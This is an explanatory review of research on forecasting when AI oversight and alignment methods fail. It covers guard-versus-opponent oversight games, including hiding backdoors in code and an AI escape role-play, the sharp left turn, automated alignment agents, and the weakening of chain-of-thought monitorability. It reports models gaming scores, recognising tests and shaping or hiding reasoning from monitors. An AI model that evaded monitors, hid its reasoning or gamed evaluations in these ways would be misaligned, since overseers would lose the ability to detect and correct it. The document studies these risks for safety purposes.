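Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another, and sooner or later the checker will be weaker than the model it checks. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how quickly such oversight gets worse. They treat it as a game between a guard, which tries to catch misconduct, and an opponent, which tries to get away with it. Many models play both roles, and each model gets a separate rating for each. The ratings are on the Elo scale from chess, on which a guard rated E_G beats an opponent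 rated E_H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a guard 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

The researchers then relate skill in the game to general ability, measured by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. They expect the game rating to be flat below some level of general ability g₁, where a model cannot play properly, and to rise in a straight line between g₁ and g₂. Above g₂, they expect it to level off because the model cannot improve further at the game. A simple counting game showed roughly this pattern.

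On the rising parts of the two lines, the guard's lead in game rating is

lead = c + (m_G − m_H) × g − m_H × Δ

where g is the guard's general rating, Δ is how far the opponent is ahead of it in general ability, m_G and m_H are the slopes for the two roles, and c is a constant for the game. A wider gap hurts the guard in proportion to m_H. Even with a constant gap, oversight gets worse over time if the opponent's slope is steeper than the guard's.

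The opponent's rating rose faster with general ability than the guard's in one of the four games, Backdoor Code, where the opponent hides a malicious function in a working program and the guard has to spot it. The guard's rating rose faster in the other three. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, who acts as the guard, picks one. The judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' stayed flat. The other two games were the party game Mafia and Wargames, a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

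Engels and colleagues also calculated how well oversight could work in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and four stages with a 95% chance of success each have an 81% chance overall. The calculation below is for a final model 400 points above the first trusted model. On Chatbot Arena, a gap of that size means that voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The best number of stages gave the following results.

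| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher rate than the rest, but a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. All of these rates are far too low for a safeguard. A guard needs a lead of 511 points in the game to win 95% of games, and about 800 to win 99%.

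A failure threshold, which the other techniques don't supply, follows from a required success rate and two slopes that measure how fast each side's skill rises with general ability. Suppose a laboratory's monitor wins 99% of the time, the laboratory would stop relying on it at 95%, and its lead shrinks by half an Elo point for every point that both models gain in general ability. The monitor would then reach 95% after about 580 points of progress, or almost four years at an assumed 150 points a year. If the lead shrinks by 0.4 or 0.6 points instead, the answer is 4.8 or 3.2 years. These inputs are invented, but lead times of this length would be long enough to develop an alternative.

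The measured slopes are probably not good enough for such a calculation yet. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their backdoors worked as programs. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no harder to detect. Once nearly every attempt produces a working backdoor, opponents can't improve much further in this way, so a straight line through today's results would predict failure too early. The models also acted as adversaries because a prompt told them to. Finally, Engels and colleagues fitted their lines to all the models together, which doesn't test whether a line fitted to weaker models predicts a stronger model's results.

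### Capabilities that have not appeared yet

The techniques so far need some sign of the failure, or of the skill behind it, in current models. But for some skills, scores stay at chance through many rounds of scaling and start to rise only when models reach a certain size. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a way to predict when that rise would start from models that still scored at chance.

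They found that fine-tuning a model on a task brings the starting point forward, and that more fine-tuning data brings it further forward. In their model, performance on the task is

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, which falls as developers use more compute. B is the score for guessing, and E is the loss at which performance starts to rise. With D fine-tuning examples,

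E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tune small models on different amounts of data, fit the curve, and extrapolate it to the few examples that a user might put in a prompt. The value of E at that point is the prediction for ordinary models that have not been fine-tuned.

They tested this on four standard benchmarks that larger models had already partly mastered. They fitted the curve to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions were close to the true starting point. They then removed the best small models one at a time to see how early the prediction would have worked.

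| Benchmark | Furthest successful prediction, in training compute | Equivalent warning if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

The warning time in months is ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(5) × 12, which assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year. That is roughly in line with recent frontier training. At threefold growth, the MMLU warning would be 16 months. The conversion also assumes that capability comes from pretraining, but much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which can make a skill appear earlier without changing pretraining loss.

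A laboratory could use the same procedure on a precursor, for example by fine-tuning current models to recognise tests and measuring how much data that takes. The warning would still be less than half the 24 months of the earlier example. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's predictions for capabilities that had already started to rise, which worked across a thousandfold difference in compute, or more than four years of fivefold annual growth. A laboratory can therefore get much longer warning from a precursor that is already measurable than from one that current models don't show at all.

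### Whether failure comes gradually

The forecasts all depend on something changing smoothly between the models that researchers can test and the ones they can't.

| Technique | Warning it could give | What has to change smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| Rare behaviours (Jones and colleagues) | Time from test to release, plus days | The share of prompts at each level of danger |
| Training data (Chen and colleagues) | Hours, for small datasets | The effect of the same kind of data on stronger models |
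| Oversight games (Engels and colleagues) | Possibly years, untested | Skill at each role as general ability rises |
| Fine-tuning small models (Snell and colleagues) | 5–11 months | The starting point as the amount of fine-tuning data changes |

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that some AI system will at some point abruptly start to generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that its good behaviour will not generalise with it. He calls this a "sharp left turn". His reason is that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, so a system that learns enough of them will become generally capable, but he thinks nothing comparable pulls it towards the goals its developers had in mind.

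Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, and for a long time appetites for food and sex did that well enough. When humans became able to reason abstractly, they invented contraception rather than starting to pursue the spread of their genes. In his illustration, a company has trained its systems to follow instructions, accept shutdown and avoid damaging side effects, all with good test results. After the turn, these trained habits fail at about the same time, because a capable system with other goals has reasons to get around each of them.

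If this is right, good results from earlier models mislead forecasters by giving them false confidence. Soares expects little further warning and says most of the evidence about the problem is already available. In a follow-up post, Soares argued that research proposals at the time neglected this problem.

One reply is that natural selection had no foresight, while developers can inspect a model, test it and correct its training as it develops. Soares accepts that this gives people a better chance. Others doubt that humans were such a sharp break from the evolutionary trend, or attribute the break to culture, which AI systems already have through their training data. Some argue that alignment generalises *further* than capabilities. The review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* traces part of this disagreement to different assumptions about how much the AI will act alone and how much people will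 supervise it, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. The comparison with evolution fits poorly if people correct a system every day, but better if the system runs a research programme for months without review, and developers are moving towards longer unsupervised work.

Studies of smaller jumps in current models are more informative than the steady growth of time horizons since 2019, because Soares would expect a steady trend right up to the turn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that some reported jumps come from the choice of measure. Scores on a benchmark that gives credit only for completely correct answers can rise suddenly while the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly. Other jumps remain under continuous measures, as Snell and colleagues found on two of their four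 benchmarks.

A sudden change in behaviour can also have a gradual cause. Small networks that learn modular arithmetic first memorise the examples and fail on new ones for a long time, then their accuracy on new ones rises abruptly. Researchers examined the networks' internals and found that the general solution had been forming gradually while the networks still relied on memorised answers. A forecaster who knew what to measure inside the networks could have predicted the rise.

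In nearly all such studies, however, the researchers decided what to measure after the jump, by studying the finished network, and then looked for it in earlier saved copies. Barez and colleagues regard forecasting as underdeveloped for the capabilities that matter to safety, but they cite one promising result on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well while the quality of its work falls. A predictor based on measurements during training anticipated reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82.

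How sudden a change looks also depends on how often anyone tests for it. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by half every quarter, so a skill that develops fully within that increase can be absent at one quarterly test and complete at the next. Testing saved copies of a model during training would catch some of these changes.

Snell and colleagues designed their method for sudden jumps, and of the four techniques it would have the best chance of predicting one if someone had thought to fine-tune for the right skill. Jones and colleagues' method still works on a new model after a jump, but it cannot predict the jump. It would also miss a model that misbehaves only when it recognises a real opportunity, because every test prompt would then have an elicitation probability near zero. What Chen and colleagues' forecaster learned from weaker models might no longer apply after a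 jump.

Extrapolating from earlier models is riskiest for the oversight results. In Wargames and Debate, stronger opponents did no better than weaker ones, which Engels and colleagues take as an encouraging sign for Debate. But in their three-phase model, a flat line can mean either that more skill no longer helps the opponent or that every model tested is still below g₁ and can't yet play the role well. If the second explanation is right, the opponent's performance will start to rise at a capability level that the existing data can't identify, and the guard's lead will shrink much faster than the fitted lines suggest.

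Whether methods fail separately or together matters as much as how suddenly they fail. If three alignment methods each have a 10% chance of failing next year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance of a jump that defeats all of them, that chance rises to about 5%. A smaller change than Soares describes could have this effect. For example, a model that understands its own situation much better than its predecessor might recognise release tests and also write its reasoning text with its monitor in mind.

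None of the four studies estimates how likely such a jump is, and their error figures don't include it, so a laboratory has to add its own estimate. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that a jump within the planning period will leave it without a working method, then ε, the risk of a gap that it has to accept, is at least 10%, however accurate its forecasts of gradual failure become.

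## How long replacement methods take to develop and validate

The examples so far have assumed that a replacement method takes 24 months. Few alignment methods have a history complete enough to check that figure, and the durations range from months to more than eight years, largely because some methods needed much more new work than others.

A repair keeps a method and changes its data or settings, as when a developer adds training examples that teach a model not to flatter. A new method within the same approach keeps the basic idea but changes part of how it is carried out. A new approach starts from a different idea, and its inventors usually have to build the tools and tests as well.

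### Five development histories

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the technical name for the training on human judgements described earlier. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict their choices from

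P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a backflip, for which nobody had a workable formula.

In January 2022, 55 months after the 2017 paper, OpenAI made language models trained in this way, called InstructGPT, the default for developers using its models. OpenAI announced the change in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) and called it the first use of its alignment research in a product. However, the models had already been in beta for more than a year, so some customers had them within 43 months. The research paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), came out in March, after the release. The starting date is also debatable, because Christiano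 and colleagues say their method follows the same basic approach as work from 2012. Counting from then would roughly double the duration.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, is a new method within that approach. It keeps the reward model and the training loop, but an AI model guided by a written list of principles makes many of the comparisons that people made before. Anthropic released Claude, trained partly with this method, in March 2023.

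OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI published the paper describing the method in December 2024, after using it on its o1 model. Measured from publication to release, the development time is zero or negative because OpenAI did the work before making it public.

Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity instead of its behaviour, took longer to be used in release decisions. In October 2023 Anthropic researchers showed that a technique called dictionary learning could split a small model's internal activity into understandable parts. In March 2025 they had four teams search for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model, and three found it, some with the help of such tools. Anthropic first included interpretability in a pre-release alignment assessment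 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The two years from the dictionary learning result to that assessment cover the development of only one tool, since the idea of inspecting networks for safety is older.

AI debate, in which a weaker judge chooses between models arguing for opposite answers, dates from 2018, when no model could argue a case in ordinary prose. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues on when weak models can and cannot judge strong ones. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

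| Method | First proposal | First convincing test | First use in a released model | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | June 2017 | 2017 on games and robots, 2020 on summarising text | Beta by January 2021, default in January 2022 | Still in use in 2026 |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | December 2022 | March 2023 | In use; Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026 |
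| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | December 2024 | By December 2024 | Under test against covert misbehaviour in September 2025 |
| Interpretability in pre-release audits | October 2023 (dictionary learning) | March 2025 | September 2025 | Supplements behavioural tests |
| AI debate | 2018 | 2024, with mixed results | None documented | Research only, as of October 2026 |

These dates suggest that a laboratory with the training infrastructure already in place can take a new method within an existing approach from publication to release in a few months. The dates don't show how long the work before publication took. They also suggest that a new approach that succeeds can take around four years. Both take much longer than a repair, and four years is well beyond the assumed 24 months.

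### What the missing methods do to the average

A table of release dates leaves out abandoned methods because they were never completed. Debate is in this table only because people still work on it.

Two other proposals from 2018 have the same status: recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of a stronger AI, and iterated amplification, which builds a strong overseer from many copies of a weaker one. Together with debate and human feedback, that makes four prominent proposals from 2017 and 2018. One reached a released model after 4.6 years and three have gone about eight years without a documented use. The average for finished methods is 4.6 years. But if every method had the same constant chance of finishing each year, the best estimate would count all the years of waiting:

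(4.6 + 3 × 8) ÷ 1 finished method ≈ 29 years

The 29-year estimate is not reliable enough to plan around, because it comes from four hand-picked cases and laboratories may be using parts of these methods without saying so. It does show that the 4.6-year figure is a poor guide for a laboratory choosing a candidate today, which can't know which one will finish. Starting several is a sensible response. If each candidate independently had a one in four chance of being ready in time, five candidates would give a 76% chance that at least one was ready.

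### Why validation can take longer than invention

Christiano and colleagues could check whether human feedback had worked by hiding the Atari game score from the learning system and using it afterwards to measure performance. Later methods mostly lack such a check. For example, no score measures whether a model that outperforms its overseers is honest with them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), explains why validation slows alignment research in particular. Nobody can safely give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers measure substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then have to judge how much the results mean. Later experiments usually expose a wrong judgement in physics, but an AI developer might release a dangerous model before anyone notices an error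 in alignment research.

Researchers can reliably test a method only on models less capable than people. Misbehaviour in these models is often easy to catch, so a good result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a model that hides its errors better.

Additional tests provide less evidence if they may all share a flaw. Suppose a well-behaved model always passes a type of test, and a scheming model, which secretly pursues its own aims, passes half the time. Starting from even odds, ten independent passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets a scheming model pass all of them, the probability after ten passes is about 17%. Bowkis and colleagues think mistakes such as ignoring a possible shared flaw could make a safety assessment badly overconfident even if every study in it is correct.

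In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that training models with deliberative alignment had sharply reduced covert misbehaviour. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Other methods share this flaw. Developing deliberative alignment apparently took less time than it is taking to determine how much of its effect is real.

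Researchers could use three kinds of evidence to learn about models that don't exist yet. One comes from an artificial gap in ability, as in "sandwiching", where non-experts use an oversight method to supervise a model on a task and experts who know the right answers check the result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes how this lets researchers measure the method before they trust it. However, the gap between a non-expert and an expert may differ from the gap between an expert and a superhuman system.

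A laboratory could also stop changing a method, predict in writing how well it will work on the next generation of models, then check the prediction. One correct prediction could be luck, but several in a row would justify some confidence in the next, barring a sudden jump between generations. If a clearly stronger model arrives every six months, three checks take 18 months, however quickly someone invented the method.

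A third way to validate a method is to attack it deliberately. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an AI to hide errors in a body of research while another team tries to find them with AI help. This tests the method against a capable opponent, but one no more capable than today's models.

Debate is still incomplete eight years after it was proposed, so better testing won't be enough. It works by breaking a claim into steps until a person can judge one of them. Experts still disagree about some of the steps in a safety assessment, such as how relevant one experiment is to another model. The steps also yield probabilities that depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing protocol has a satisfactory way to combine them.

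### The 18-month estimate

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, johnswentworth (2022) estimates that a laboratory using the best idea available would take about 18 months to implement it, run some basic tests and deploy it. He thought the real figure was probably under six months and added the rest because projects overrun.

He concluded from it that if AI systems are more than 18 months from a rapid rise in capability, researchers should improve their understanding and look for better ideas, whether the rise is ten years away or a hundred. Recruitment has a longer horizon, up to about five years, because a talented newcomer may need to study for three to five years first.

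johnswentworth said he based the estimate on roughly how long complicated software projects take. He said that if one takes longer, either the engineers have run into an unsolved research problem or the organisation is badly run. The estimate is therefore an upper bound for engineering. It excludes the time needed to invent a method, and its "basic tests" are far less than the validation described above. InstructGPT took at least twice as long from the 2017 paper to its beta, but this doesn't contradict him, because much of that time went on research into making the method work for language. It suggests that the best current idea often still contains a research problem that nobody sees until they try to implement it.

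One commenter, sudo, replied that anyone who expects short timelines should be trying to shorten the gap. Paying engineers to build today's best idea into production models might be wasted if there are decades left, but very important if there are only two years. The earlier example supports this. The laboratory had a 79% chance of being ready, and cutting a year from the replacement time without changing the spread would raise that to about 95%. A year of extra warning would have the same effect, but the laboratory has more control over its engineering than over the accuracy of forecasts.

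Much of this preparation would be useful for more than one method. Training systems that accept a new method without a rewrite, test suites with known answers, and an agreed approval process all shorten the later work. Building one particular method into production in advance is harder to justify, because the laboratory may have a better idea a year later.

Daniel Paleka replied that if dangerous systems arrive within ten years, they are more likely to resemble current models, so the date affects which research is useful. Interpretability tools designed for one kind of network might fail completely on another. johnswentworth agreed that the kind of system matters a great deal, but thought researchers should study that question directly instead of estimating dates. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research*, a post written partly in response, accepts most of his premises but rejects his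 conclusion.

johnswentworth never claimed that dates are irrelevant at short range. He said they matter once there is a significant probability of takeoff within about 18 months, and in 2022 most forecasters thought there wasn't. Anyone who finds the AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026 even half credible should now care about timing by his own test.

### Serial and parallel research

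Adding people speeds up research that can be done in parallel, such as testing ten models with ten teams. It doesn't speed up serial work, which has to happen in order. Nobody can analyse a training run before it ends, or build on a concept before someone has thought of it.

In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year chunks. The other 100 form four chunks that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If powerful AI is 26 years away, speeding up its arrival by two years is fatal, even if doing so completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. He thinks studying the behaviour of existing models is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts is mostly serial, since it can take a new generation of researchers to drop a bad framework.

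For a single project the relation is roughly

time = S + P ÷ n

where S is the serial part, P is how long the parallel part would take at the present staffing, and n is how many times larger the workforce becomes. If nine months of a 24-month replacement are serial, ten times the workforce brings the total to 10.5 months and a hundred times brings it to just over nine.

One commenter on the post pointed to the speed of wartime engineering and observed that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory. The reply was that engineers can only divide up a problem once somebody knows how to solve it in principle, which isn't yet true of alignment. Another commenter noted that interpretability also has serial parts, such as working out how to interpret a new kind of network. The disagreement is about what sort of solution will be good enough. Most of the work may be parallel if methods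 that work for the next generation of models suffice and those models can help with the generation after, but adding researchers helps much less if safety needs a general theory first.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that the amount of work that must be done in sequence can change. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or ways to divide and combine their work. For example, an accurate simulator would let engineers try many changes to a factory at once instead of one after another. In alignment, a small test that reliably predicted the result of a much larger one would have the same effect.

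### What automated researchers can do so far

AI systems already do some alignment research, and they are very fast when a computer can score the result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to improve how a weak model trains a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it recovered between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

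The best method, developed in five days, carried over to mathematics (94%) and partly to code (47%). But it produced no statistically significant improvement in its first realistic test, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. They tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, and suspect that the agents had exploited peculiarities of the small models.

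The larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model of roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. After reading the other agents' results, it tried again, continuing for up to 48 hours.

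On each benchmark the score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed:

closed = (score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. The evaluator rejected methods that significantly damaged general ability. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.

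The agents found improvements for all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The leading methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the methods helped with almost every problem.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts and so may partly reflect luck. The size of the agents' lead also depends on the human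 baseline. On deception the agents closed 85% of the gap, against 20% for the average human proposal, but Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner treat the comparison as evidence for a division of labour in which agents search and people refine.

The researchers also ran a test closer to a real release, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. This version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents had optimised for the same automated audit used to measure the 65%, and the researchers did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

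Most of this is repair work, with some new methods within existing approaches. The agents mainly refined published techniques: 98% of the proposals on sycophancy involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For failures that have already been described and can be measured, such agents could plausibly cut development from months to days. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that the agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that failures which only appear over days of work will slow the agents down. Five agents shared about 150 attempts, so each went through roughly 30 rounds. If one trial took five days instead of half an hour, 30 rounds would take five months.

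A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating, most of them for rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. No flagged attempt became a reported result, but the researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Using AI to invent methods faster may make validating them slower. Bowkis and colleagues expect that training on human approval will leave mainly the errors reviewers miss, and that AI systems that do research will make the same mistakes if they share the same training. Bodkin and colleagues worry that the volume of AI research could overwhelm reviewers well before AI produces anything experts can't understand. They propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defence, and stop work on it if they can't. These audits would make the checking more meaningful but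 would also take time.

In the 24-month example, development took twelve months and validation six. If agents cut development to one month, the total falls to 13 months. If the extra output then doubles validation to twelve months, the total rises to 19. The time saved depends at least as much on validation as on development, and nobody has shown that agents can invent a new approach.

### Handing unfinished research to AI

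An agenda that people can't finish in time might still be worth starting if future AI systems will do much of the research. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that partial work gives those systems a direction, so people can rely less on the AI's judgement about what to study. He mainly means theoretical fields such as decision theory, which might need decades of human effort, and thinks that clarifying their basic concepts now would make later instructions to those systems more precise.

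Charbel-Raphaël replied that short timelines still reduce the usefulness of such work, probably by a factor of ten. Theory takes time away from monitoring current models and from policy work. It might also point AI researchers in the wrong direction, and people who already work on it have an obvious motive to find the argument convincing. On his estimate, a long-term agenda would have to be ten times as valuable as the near-term alternative, if both had time to finish, to justify the same amount of time. The factor is a guess, but Nesov gives no figure, and his argument shows only that the work has some value.

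The handover also requires someone willing to take over the work. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that a laboratory's AI workforce will pursue an agenda only if the laboratory's leaders, or the AI systems they defer to, take it seriously. He advised researchers to make their work credible and leave engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes fewer resources. johnswentworth expected outsiders to use public models for their own agendas, regardless of what the leaders thought. Lucas Teixeira answered that laboratories would keep most of the computing power for themselves. Laboratories also have the newest models first. Bodkin and colleagues note that they used Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them.

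The August study offers the first evidence, though indirect, on whether a human starting point helps. Chen, Wen and Kirchner began 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. When the researchers removed the survey of earlier research from a run on sycophancy, however, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That was a single run, so the drop may be chance. The results suggest that agents benefit more from existing work than from being told where to begin. But these agents could use benchmarks to tell which directions were working, and decision theory has no such benchmarks.

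## Two forecasts checked against what happened

Two of the methods described at the start, reading a model's chain of thought and testing its behaviour before release, had clearly weakened by late 2026. Researchers had warned about both. Most of the warnings and measurements have firm dates, so we can work out how much lead time the warnings gave.

### The warnings about reading the chain of thought

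The most prominent warning was *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), published in July by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several smaller organisations. Its subtitle described the readable chain of thought as a "fragile" opportunity for AI safety. In October, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) restated two ways developers could lose this opportunity, by changing what they reward in reinforcement learning or by adopting an architecture in which the model reasons in its internal state instead of in words. The warning identified a method and some likely causes of failure, but not the capability level or date at which the method would fail.

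*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), from the same month, turned the worry into conditions for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. For a safety case to rest on chain-of-thought monitoring, leading models would have to keep producing reasoning that a monitor can read, and developers would have to show that models can't cause a catastrophe without such reasoning. The researchers asked readers to bet on the paper's assumptions in prediction markets, which would at least attach probabilities to them.

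The next measurements were reassuring. On 18 December, OpenAI introduced a set of monitorability tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025). The underlying study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning texts were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale then in use. A developer who wanted more oversight could run a smaller model at a higher reasoning effort, which would match a larger model's ability but use more compute.

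In March 2026 OpenAI and several universities measured controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. A low score is good for monitoring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning text probably can't hide much in it. The scores of 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Models struggled even when the researchers told them about a monitor. Larger models scored higher, but additional training after pretraining lowered the score. A forecaster could have predicted higher or lower scores for the next generation, depending on which trend seemed stronger.

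AISI's warning followed in May. For the report *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists more than twenty ways this could happen, but it doesn't give a date either. It says that existing techniques largely work on today's systems and that the emerging alternatives are too immature to compensate if they erode. Jordan Taylor added, as a personal view, that people could usually still catch an AI that misbehaved deliberately, and that the main threat was the general growth of capabilities.

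### What OpenAI and AISI measured next

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on safety tests that accompanied the release, the company reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. Controllability had risen steeply over three successive models. For reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the scores were:

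| Model | Controllability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

How foreseeable this jump looks depends on the scale. A percentage can't rise above 100, so forecasters often convert it to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), before they extend a trend. On that scale the three scores are −4.1, −1.7 and 0.4, which is close to a straight line. A forecaster who had only the first two scores and assumed another equal step would have predicted 68% for Astra using log-odds, or 30.5% using the percentages themselves.

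Two points are a weak basis for a trend line, and the right scale is easy to pick once the result is known. The forecast would also have come late, because it required measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, the model immediately before Astra. A score of 16.1% alone would hardly have alarmed anyone, because the best score in the March study had been nearly as high.

In March, OpenAI found that training after pretraining made models less able to control their reasoning text. With Astra, this ability increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI says it had not seen in earlier models. A forecast based on the March trend would have got the direction of change wrong within six months.

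The method also assumes that models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and that assumption weakened at the same time. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. At Astra's launch, the newsletter Transformer reported that the model could solve problems that take a human expert about half an hour, roughly ten times the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI's December figure was about 40 minutes for a strong competition student, up from about 6 minutes for the best model it had tested before.

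A rise from 6 to 40 minutes is log₂(40 ÷ 6) = 2.7 doublings. At one doubling a year, it should have taken 2.7 years, and at the doubling times METR has measured for ordinary time horizons (89 to 207 days), 8 to 19 months. It came with a single new model. The comparison is loose, because METR's tasks don't limit how much reasoning models can write, and both of AISI's figures are estimates of how long a student would need. Some of the jump may also be growth that came early, in which case the next few models will improve more slowly. But a planner who started from 6 minutes and used any of these rates would have expected models to reach 40 minutes much later.

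AISI's 2 December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI had been tracking these properties in its tests since May, so its expectations were at most seven months old.

### Whether the predicted causes were the real ones

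The 2025 warning concerned rewards and architecture, but OpenAI doubts that either explains Astra's higher controllability. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text when grading the model in training, and quite confident that no architectural change was responsible. It found a correlation between controllability and the ability to do tasks without written reasoning, and is still investigating.

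Outsiders can't easily check this. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a more efficient design, and that several safety experts were alarmed. They mainly feared that competitors would follow Astra's example and take the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

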